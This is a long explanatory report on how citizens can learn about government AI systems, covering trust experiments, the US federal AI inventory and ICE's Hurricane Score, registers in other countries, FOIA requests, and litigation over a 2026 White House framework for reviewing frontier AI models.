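Access unsurprisingly did less, since a refused visa applicant wants to know what was wrong with her application. Access helps the public mainly through experts, and an experiment on people's immediate reactions can't measure that benefit.

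In 2025, Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested how people respond to learning about the risks of government AI. They gave about 1,200 UK adults descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and policing. Descriptions that stressed efficiency increased trust but also made people feel they had less control. When descriptions also said that the decisions might be hard to understand or challenge, and that the government might find it hard to stop relying on the system, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

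An agency would be wrong to take this result as a reason to publicise the efficiency and keep quiet about the risks, because the risks are real for many systems and people who know about them are better informed. The result suggests that some of the public's present trust depends on not having heard about the risks, which is plausible given how few people have heard of particular government systems.

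People's reactions also depend on whether the system could affect them. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes three surveys on welfare decisions with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and the UK. Participants chose between waiting longer, for instance eight weeks, for a human official's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many would accept slightly more errors for a faster decision, but people who received benefits were significantly more reluctant.

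The researchers also asked each group to answer as the other would. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI. In the UK, where half the participants received Universal Credit, the researchers offered bonuses for accurate guesses, but non-recipients still overestimated recipients' trust. Recipients were better at predicting the views of non-recipients.

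This is a problem for any government that uses average opinion to decide whether a welfare system is acceptable. In the US sample, which matched the population, only about 20% of participants received benefits. If, hypothetically, 70% of non-recipients and 40% of recipients accepted a system, overall acceptance would be 64%, and a minister could accurately say that most people accepted it. The government can't rely on non-recipients on a citizens' panel to correct for this, because they tend to misjudge recipients' views even when they are paid to get them right.

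Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official increased trust only slightly. The appeal was hypothetical, and people who have dealt with a benefits office may have had good reason to doubt that it would help. Many of the UK participants preferred a human case worker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. People who resented AI in welfare decisions also tended to trust the government less, but this is a correlation, and the distrust could just as well be causing the resentment.

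### Trust and trustworthiness

Disclosure should aim to help people decide whom to trust, not to raise trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes the trust people give from trustworthiness. A person or institution is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable. She argues that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse trust to those who don't, and that they need evidence they can assess to do this.

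Suppose a government runs ten fraud-detection models, five sound and five badly flawed, and 60% of people trust each one. It then publishes friendly explanations that raise trust in all ten to 80%. A better form of disclosure might raise trust in the sound models to 80% and lower it in the flawed ones to 30%, for an average of 55%. Researchers who measured only average trust would count the friendly explanations as a success and the better disclosure as a failure, even though the friendly explanations led more people to trust the flawed models.

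To learn whether disclosure helps people tell sound systems from flawed ones, researchers have to vary the quality of the system as well as the disclosure. Grimmelikhuijsen varied the transparency but did not compare sound algorithms with flawed ones, so his results can't show this. Nyhan's documents all supported a true account. The complete versions moved people towards the truth, but official documents supporting a false account might have been just as persuasive.

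Myrick's experiments and the welfare surveys did vary quality, and people responded sensibly. They preferred operations that succeeded, and many limited how many extra errors they would accept for a faster decision. But the researchers told participants outright whether an operation had succeeded or what the error rate was. Governments rarely publish anything so clear, and it is harder to infer a system's quality from a technical description or an official's explanation.

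The closest tests of that skill come from computer science, and their results are discouraging. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

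The participants in both studies were using a model to do a task, which differs from judging an agency from outside. But if people using a model miss its errors, citizens reading a paragraph about one on a government website are unlikely to do better. An independently measured error rate would probably help citizens more than a description of how the model works.

### What imaginary cases leave out

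Nearly all the evidence on government secrecy and government AI comes from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and then judge. Myrick took more care than most to make hers believable, and over 90% of the 400 people who assessed them found them somewhat or very realistic. She also excluded the fastest readers from the analysis, and the results were much the same among participants who remembered whether the operation had been secret.

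However realistic the vignettes in the welfare surveys were, no participant would lose rent money if the imaginary AI rejected a claim. Participants also read about each system once and answered within minutes, whereas people learn about a real scandal over months, from newspapers, neighbours and politicians who disagree about what happened.

The bigger limitation, which surveys share, is that the researcher has to tell participants about the secret. Myrick's results therefore concern shallow secrets, or deep ones that have already become public.

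A more useful experiment would use real government systems that independent testers had already examined. Participants would read what the agency had published about each system and decide how much to trust it, and the researchers would compare their answers with the test results. If people trusted the systems that had failed as much as those that had passed, the published descriptions would be of little use for judging the systems.

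## Official lists of government AI systems

Citizens can most easily find a government's own description of its AI systems in a register, also called an inventory. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in 2020. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 69 active registers worldwide. The US federal inventory is especially useful to study because agencies have filled it in for several years, so readers can compare their descriptions of the same system over time.

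### How the US inventory works

An executive order from December 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 require US federal agencies to list their AI uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the questionnaire and combines the answers into one public file. Each entry covers one use of AI, not one piece of software. For example, two Justice Department bureaus each had an entry for the same commercial database.

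The 2025 release has 36 fields. They cover the problem the agency wants to solve, the benefits it expects, the system's outputs, its vendor, and the data behind it. Agencies have to answer the questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for "high-impact" systems that are already in use.

OMB calls a use of AI high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that some kinds of use, such as law enforcement and biometrics, are high-impact, but an agency's chief AI officer can decide that a particular use is not. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, watch for harm and offer a way to appeal. The Biden administration had used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which the Trump administration merged in 2025.

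Agencies can leave a lot out of these lists. *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), an archived page from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), says the executive order covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, and those only "to the extent practicable". *AI at DHS* (2024), by Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, adds that the department's intelligence offices and national security systems come under separate rules.

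The lists include much less detail about common commercial products than about other systems. For 2025, OMB moved these products to a separate file, where each agency only marks the tasks it uses them for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but OMB did not ask what data their staff gave it or who checked its answers.

The contents of a list also depend on how the agency defines AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, has a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment that recommends whether to detain certain people after an arrest. Hysen said the department does not consider it AI. Someone who wants to know whether software influences detention could therefore read every AI entry and miss one of the most important tools.

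The agencies do most of the checking themselves. At Homeland Security in 2024, officials in each part of the department classified their own systems with help from lawyers, three central offices reviewed the results, and Hysen made the final decisions. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 20 agencies' early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. In a separate review, the GAO found that Homeland Security did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not.

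### One entry from 2024 to 2026

ICE began using a tool called the Hurricane Score in February 2019. It assigned a score from 1 to 5 to people ICE was monitoring outside detention, with a higher score meaning a higher predicted risk of absconding. Officers could consider the score when deciding how strictly to supervise someone.

Campaigners knew about the tool before the detailed 2024 inventory came out in December. Mijente's campaign report *Automating Deportation* (June 2024) listed it among ICE's "seemingly AI-powered" tools. Another group, Just Futures Law, wrote to Hysen to question the tool's fairness. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024) reported that he replied in October with a description of the tool and some of its inputs. The tool was therefore a shallow secret, known to exist but not fully disclosed,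 when the inventory made some of its details public.

Homeland Security classified the score as rights-impacting, so ICE had to meet OMB's new safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. During the review, officials found that ICE was not testing the algorithm enough for bias. They compared its scores with records of who had absconded, and concluded that its accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin.

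The test counts in favour of the rules behind the inventory, because officials might not have run it without a deadline. But Hysen published the conclusion without the figures, and a model can be equally accurate for two groups while harming one more than the other. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 people in each group. In the first group, 80 of those mistakes are people wrongly rated high-risk, compared with 20 in the second. The model is 90% accurate for both groups, but people in the first are four times as likely to face stricter supervision because of a mistake.

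A year later, ICE gave different answers about the same tool. The table draws on Das and colleagues and on *Hurricane Score*, DHS AI Explorer's independent copy of the 2025 entry.

| Subject | 2024 release | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Response to the risks | Error analysis during testing, and performance monitoring | Officers treat the score as one of many factors |
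| Demographic inputs | Included country of origin | Sex or gender, and age |
| Contesting a result | Established fallback and escalation process | Law, operational limitations or government guidance rules out an appeal |

ICE did not explain any of these changes. It may have rebuilt the model without country of origin, or it may have changed only its description of the model. The new answer about appeals is particularly unhelpful because the questionnaire combines three reasons in one option. A person with a high score can't tell whether a statute forbids her appeal or ICE finds appeals impractical.

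ICE also reported that the tool had passed an "independent review" by the chief AI officer. He works for the same department, so most readers would not consider the review independent.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explained that the model also took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. Closer monitoring raised the score, which could then justify even closer monitoring. This problem would have been very hard to spot in the 2025 entry, where ICE described the relevant inputs only as "case management details and participant actions".

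Homeland Security retired the Hurricane Score in a mid-2026 update. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, who guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. A reader who followed the entry from 2024 to 2026 would know what the tool was for and roughly how it worked, but not how many people had received a score of 5 or how many of them would have kept their appointments anyway.

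### Comparing three releases

In a November 2026 study, Das and colleagues compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases of the whole inventory. The number of entries grew from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36.

This growth does not reliably measure how much more AI the government uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 21 agencies submitted entries in 2023 and 41 in 2025, so some of the increase came from agencies that had not reported before. The totals also depend on the date of the count. The study's files show a 69% rise from 2024 to 2025, while news outlets reported that federal AI uses had more than doubled in a year. The outlets probably used an early count for 2024, like the Federation of American Scientists' figure of just over 1,700.

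To track individual systems across the three files, the researchers had to match entries that described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, the numbers in the other two files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had none. The researchers first linked entries from the same agency with identical or nearly identical titles. They then scored the remaining pairs for similarity from 0 to 1, with the title counting for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%. An algorithm chose the best overall set of one-to-one pairs, and the lead author reviewed the plausible ones by hand.

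The scores alone would not have been enough to identify matches. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were a match and scored 0.51, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which were not a match.

This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, and 150 systems had matches across all three releases. The other 801 entries from 2024 had no accepted match. Agencies may have abandoned, renamed, split or merged those systems, and the inventory does not show which.

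In 2024, agencies called 272 of the matched uses rights-impacting or safety-impacting. In 2025, they labeled 228 of these high-impact, but not the other 44, about one in six. They labeled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact but determined not", which requires a written reason. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which doesn't require a reason, and gave none for 18 of them. Agencies no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for any of the 44.

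Agencies also moved some systems the other way. Thirteen of the 1,045 matched uses that had neither label in 2024 became high-impact. The 44 changes are therefore poor evidence of a coordinated effort to avoid the rules, and some may have been correct. But readers can't check them, because even the written reasons were often generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which just restated the definition, for all 32 of its uses in the "determined not" category.

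Sometimes two offices classified the same tool differently. The Office of Justice Programs considered PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, to be high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

The study also checked whether agencies had become more open about the same systems, comparing answers only where the rules required one in both years. For four such questions, on subjects such as personal data and security approval, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers in 2025, after leaving whole columns blank in 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared, as it left whole columns blank in 2025 that it had filled in the year before.

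A trend for the whole government would therefore mostly reflect how two departments filled in a form. The lost information could still matter a great deal for a particular system. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail and listed race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. In 2025 it left those answers blank, so a veteran who read only the newer entry would not learn that the model had ever used race.

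Das and colleagues call the result "palimpsestic accountability", after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. An answer can disappear because OMB dropped the question, because the agency reclassified the system or left the answer blank, or because the system itself changed. Readers can't tell from the latest release which of these happened. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a public log of changes, and a stated reason for every reclassification. These would take little work, since the agencies already know which of last year's entries they are editing.

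The study relies entirely on what agencies wrote, so it can show that an agency stopped describing a safeguard, but not that staff stopped applying it. Veterans Affairs completed its risk management answers for most of its high-impact uses after an April 2026 deadline, which suggests that some of the blanks were due to lateness rather than a decision to hide something.

### The Homeland Security inventory

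The high-impact label matters most at Homeland Security, where the systems can affect whether officers search, detain or deport someone. FedScoop reported that in the January 2026 release, the department labelled 51 active uses high-impact and decided that another 46 were not, although they had been presumed to be.

DHS usually argues that a person reviews what the software produces. In 2024, Hysen decided that the surveillance towers on the border were not rights-impacting because the AI only distinguishes people from other objects, and agents check every alert before acting. He still told the border agency to apply the safeguards because of the public interest in the towers. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticised the department for interpreting "a principal basis" too narrowly. Froude (2026) called the argument from human review a fallacy in *The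 Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*.

The critics have the better argument when a tool chooses which people officers look at. An officer can reject a bad lead, but the software has already influenced which names she sees. Hysen's decision about the Hurricane Score also weakens the department's case, because he classified it as rights-impacting even though officers were supposed to weigh every score alongside other facts.

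Some changes in the mid-2026 update were hard to explain. According to FedScoop, the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a stage that can exempt a tool from the safeguards. The department also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. It deserves some credit for updating its entries before the next annual release.

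Levinson-Waldman and Stafford of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to the summary of their argument in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the public does not get enough detail to assess the risks and effects of specific systems.

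The GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. That finding does not refute the criticism, because an agency can fill in a field without disclosing much. For example, ICE reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, but gave no monitoring results or error rate. It also reported that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models, which run on the border agency's systems.

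Agencies leave other systems off the public list or add them late. EconoTimes also reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal inventory that officials had left off the public one without formal justification. In August 2026, the FBI's chief AI officer mentioned 139 approved uses, when the public inventory showed 50, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau said the additional uses would appear in the next annual release.

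The rules may also become easier to avoid. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses. In 2024, Hysen had a narrower power to waive OMB's safeguards and never used it for a system in operation.

### Registers in other countries

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% are for internal use, but a tool that only civil servants use can still affect the people whose files they handle. The paper concluded that the register contains little information about how staff use their judgement or deal with uncertain results, and that it offers "visibility without contestability". The government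 plans to replace this first version by the end of 2026.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes some fields that the US questionnaire lacks, such as the senior official responsible for a tool and how well its model performs. It applies to central government tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people, with exemptions for matters such as national security. A minister said in late 2026 that the government does not centrally track the use of AI models. Without central tracking, it is hard to tell how many records are missing.

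The Dutch national register has a field for a system's legal basis, which is also missing from the US one. Research reviewed by Das and colleagues found that Dutch organisations have been selective about what they disclose and very uneven in how they manage their entries. Das and colleagues also cite a 2026 project in which Íñigo de Troya and colleagues worked with participants to map systems using register entries. The exercise uncovered problems, such as wrongful benefit denials, that were not apparent from the entry.

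In Germany, Iman Peljto, Xenia Heilmann and Mattia Cerrato found in 2026 that two register platforms had no published requirement to update entries and did not keep earlier versions. If ICE had used such a platform, a reader in 2026 could not have learned that its answer about appeals had changed unless somebody had saved a copy of the old one.

The European Union is building a database of high-risk AI systems under its AI Act. Companies must register most kinds of high-risk system they supply, and public authorities must register their use of them. The authorities must also include a summary of their assessment of each system's effects on fundamental rights. These summaries could tell citizens more about harm than most registers do.

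Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. A European equivalent of the Hurricane Score would therefore probably be in that section. The Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for most high-risk government systems until 2 December 2027, so citizens can't yet learn much from the database.

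Only 18% of countries in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI require such disclosure. A September 2026 comparison by Dipto Das and Shion Guha, covering 72 countries, found that registers share a core of descriptive fields but rarely ask about appeals, risks or external evaluation, the information that someone harmed by a system would need most.

### Whether registers are worth the effort

Some evidence supports the charge that registers are a box-ticking exercise. In the 2025 US release, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the high-impact systems they were already using, and most of those blanks came from Veterans Affairs. Fewer than one in five high-impact entries reported established training for operators. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued in 2022 that registers can do harm by presenting systems as neutral tools and leaving out the political disputes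 around them.

Defenders of registers point to their practical uses. The Federation of American Scientists argues that inventories help the government track successes and risks, and show vendors what agencies need. The Canadian government hopes its register will help departments avoid building the same thing twice. An entry also gives journalists and campaigners the name of a system to cite in a records request. Researchers have used the US inventory to expose its own failings. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticises the department for leaving questions about impact unanswered, but argues that it should keep publishing.

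The defenders are right that even a poor register is better than none, as long as people don't mistake it for proof that the systems are safe. The Hurricane Score's bias test suggests that a register does the most good when the government attaches consequences to it. Those consequences also give agencies a reason to avoid the high-impact label, so someone outside the agencies should check how they apply the label.

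Short entries can also mislead readers. Sanders and Schneier point out that some uses that sound alarming are not new. For example, prisons have for decades used statistics to assign prisoners to security levels, although such systems are often biased and ineffective. A one-sentence description rarely shows whether an agency has started something new or added AI to an old procedure.

### What a reader can find out

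The table compares the 36 fields in the 2025 US release with the five questions a citizen needs to answer.

| Question | What agencies have to report | What the fields leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system exist? | Name, agency, stage and start date | Classified systems, and tools the agency doesn't consider AI |
| What is it for, and under what law? | Problem, benefits and outputs | The law that permits it |
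| How well does it work? | Whether the agency tested a high-impact system | The test results and error rates |
| Whom does it harm? | Demographic inputs, and potential impacts if high-impact | How many people it harmed, and differences between groups |
| Who answers for it? | Bureau and contact address, and any appeal process if high-impact | A named official responsible for errors |

A reader can usually answer the first question and half of the second. For the other three, she mostly learns whether an agency says it has a procedure. The 2024 questionnaire came closer to answering the question about harm because it included an item on what agencies had done to detect and reduce differences in performance between demographic groups. OMB removed that item in 2025.

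An entry in an official list is much better evidence that a system exists than a missing entry is that it doesn't. Agencies have little reason to invent systems, although Homeland Security's early inventories included some ideas that it never put into practice. A system that isn't listed may not exist, but it may also be classified, too new for the last annual release, or outside the agency's definition of AI. A citizen who suspects that a model scored her claim therefore can't rule that out just because the model isn't listed.

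## Records obtained through information requests and courts

A citizen who finds a system in an official list can ask for the records behind the entry. If an agency says it tested a tool, a test report probably exists, and the law may entitle her to read it. More than a hundred countries have freedom of information (FOI) laws, which let people demand government records unless an exemption applies. The US law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), covers federal agencies.

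### From a request to a ruling

A citizen who wants to know how often a federal benefits model flags honest claimants can write to the agency and describe the records she wants, such as test reports and letters to the vendor. She doesn't have to give a reason. But the law entitles her only to existing records, so if the agency never measured the model's false positive rate, it doesn't have to do so for her.

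After receiving a request, agency staff search their files. They normally have 20 working days to tell the requester what they will release, although many requests take far longer. The wording of the request matters. A request for "all records about AI" could take years to process, while one for "the fraud algorithm" may miss the relevant report if staff call the system "the scoring tool".

The agency can withhold records under nine exemptions, and five of them come up often with AI. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal advice and legally privileged documents, and Exemption 7 covers some law enforcement records. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from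 that part.

If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within it and then sue. She is at a disadvantage in court because the government's lawyers have read the records and she hasn't. To address this, a federal appeals court in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) required the agency to list the records it was withholding, describe each one, and state the exemption it claimed. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index.

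The judge then decides whether the exemptions apply. The agency has to justify withholding the records. The judge can read them in private but usually relies on the index and officials' sworn statements. In national security cases, judges tend to accept any explanation that seems logical and plausible. According to the Justice Department's summary of one such case, *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), the judge's main question under both Exemptions 1 and 3 was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A judge who has never run an intelligence operation will find it hard to reject an official's claim that it would.

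### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has any records. In the 1970s the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, with deep-sea mining as its cover story. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the operation out of the press, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Americans call this a "Glomar response", and British law also allows it.

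A Vaughn index turns a deep secret into a shallow one, since the requester learns that the records exist. An agency can prevent this with a Glomar response, in which it refuses to confirm or deny that the records exist and so doesn't have to produce an index. The response works only if the agency gives it whether or not there are records. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency runs a model that scores travellers. If the agency always refuses to confirm or deny, her estimate should stay at 30%. If it instead says it has no records in half the cases where that is true, and refuses to answer in all other cases, a refusal should raise her estimate to about 46%.

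An agency can have a legitimate reason to refuse to say whether records exist, even when it has none. The same response also appeals to an agency that only wants to avoid embarrassment, and a requester can't easily tell the difference. The agency must persuade a judge that admitting the records exist would itself cause harm that an exemption covers.

In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public. The courts later let the CIA keep the records secret. An official entry in a register can help a requester in the same way, because an agency can hardly refuse to confirm that it has a tool it has already described.

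A reply that no records exist is not always conclusive either. US law lets an agency respond as if a few kinds of record were outside FOIA, including some on criminal informants and some classified FBI files on terrorism. The agency may then tell the requester that it found nothing.

### The White House framework for reviewing AI models

A 2026 dispute shows how much a requester can learn from a complete refusal. The government withheld information about how it reviewed AI models built by private companies.

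On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, companies could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other "trusted partners", which companies and officials would choose together.

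The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also doesn't define "covered frontier model", and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Companies may not have felt entirely free to decline. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), on 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting an undisclosed group of trusted partners use one of the models.

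Meanwhile, the public was losing access to new assessments of AI models from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing them. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House in June, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August why the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

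By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

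The centre still published some material after the order. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, lists items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released after the order. Officials may have allowed exceptions or relaxed the order later. Either way, outsiders can't assume they see everything the centre finds.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official said that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried other companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

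### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sent requests to four federal agencies on 7 August. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which the government and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. It didn't ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. Leaving these out was sensible, since it seemed to remove the government's best reason for refusing.

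The group also asked the agencies to expedite the request, which FOIA allows when someone whose main work is informing the public shows that the matter is urgent. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), the only substantive answer came on 17 August, when the cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy appealed the next day.

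Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, shortly before the ordinary 20 working days ran out. The agencies had only ten days to decide whether to expedite the request, however, and a requester can go to court if they miss that deadline. Its proposed order would have required a complete search by 15 September and the records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

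The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce the key documents. The cyber director's office replied for all four agencies on 30 October, 12 weeks after the request. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and wrote that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

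### What the list of withheld records reveals

The government still had to list the records. The table is based on the description of that list in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
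| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework exists, and it is short. By 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials had begun telling companies which partners could have early access, and they were still doing so after Protect Democracy sued. Whatever rules they used in June, they weren't applying the finished document.

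Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis of both programmes. In response, the government listed a draft written nine days before the president signed the order, but no final legal opinion. Perhaps nobody wrote one, or perhaps the search missed it. The list also omits the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, which the group had requested.

The list doesn't show what the framework requires, which companies take part, which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Readers also can't tell from it how many partners there are, because one email could name 50 partners and ten emails could all name the same one.

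The government gave a separate reason for each exemption. Under Exemption 1, it wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Under Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain cyber threat information that companies share with the government. It claimed Exemption 4 because the names of the trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Under Exemption 5, it cited presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice.

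The case for hiding the partners' names is fairly strong. An attacker might find it useful to know that a water company has early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws. Customer lists are also a standard example of confidential business information, although a court might ask whether a list that officials helped to choose still belongs only to the AI company.

Withholding every word of the framework is harder to justify. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, and the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. That official may have been wrong. US rules also let senior officials classify a document after someone has requested it, so a judge would probably want to know when and why they classified this one. The 2015 law also seems not to fit this case well, because the government wrote the framework rather than receiving it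 from a company. The framework also appears to fail the Gutmann and Thompson test, since the government is hiding the whole policy.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November, and there appears to have been none by early December. A judge could still order some or all of the records released.

Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would reveal only how the government reviews private companies' models, not which models the government uses or how well they work. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) describes a lawsuit closer to that question, brought on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI, which produces text and images.

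### Delay

Twelve weeks is quick for a contested request. The Knight Institute has described delay as an obstacle to learning about government AI through FOI requests. Delay is especially harmful with AI because agencies keep changing their models. If a requester waits two years for a test report, the agency may have retrained the model by then.

A British example shows why the wait can be worth it. In 2024, after spending about a year obtaining them, the campaign group Privacy International published records about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a Home Office tool that recommends which migrants' cases officials should act on. The Home Office maintained that a person reviewed every recommendation. Training material in the records suggested that officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

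Registers leave out details such as whether staff have to do extra work to disagree with the software. An agency that requires this extra work could still truthfully report that a human makes the final decision.

### What courts have required

People can also sue over what a system does rather than request its records. If the judge can't see how the system works, the judge has to decide whether that should count against the government or the person challenging the system. Courts have reached different conclusions.

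| Case | System | What stayed secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, the Netherlands, 2020 | Selected people for fraud investigations | Risk model and indicators | Court struck down the legislation behind it |
| Houston teachers, Texas, 2017 | Scored teachers on pupils' test results | Vendor's code and calculations | Judge let the due process claim go ahead, and the parties settled |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | Scored defendants' risk of reoffending | How the vendor weighted its factors | Court allowed the scores, with warnings |

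SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing and much else, then produced reports on those who seemed worth investigating for fraud. Several campaign groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state. The state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It also told the court that SyRI was simpler and less intrusive than the campaigners believed.

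The court in The Hague said it couldn't check this because the state hadn't given it the model either. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life. The public learned from the judgment that SyRI lacked adequate safeguards, but not how accurate it was, because the court didn't require the state to publish the model.

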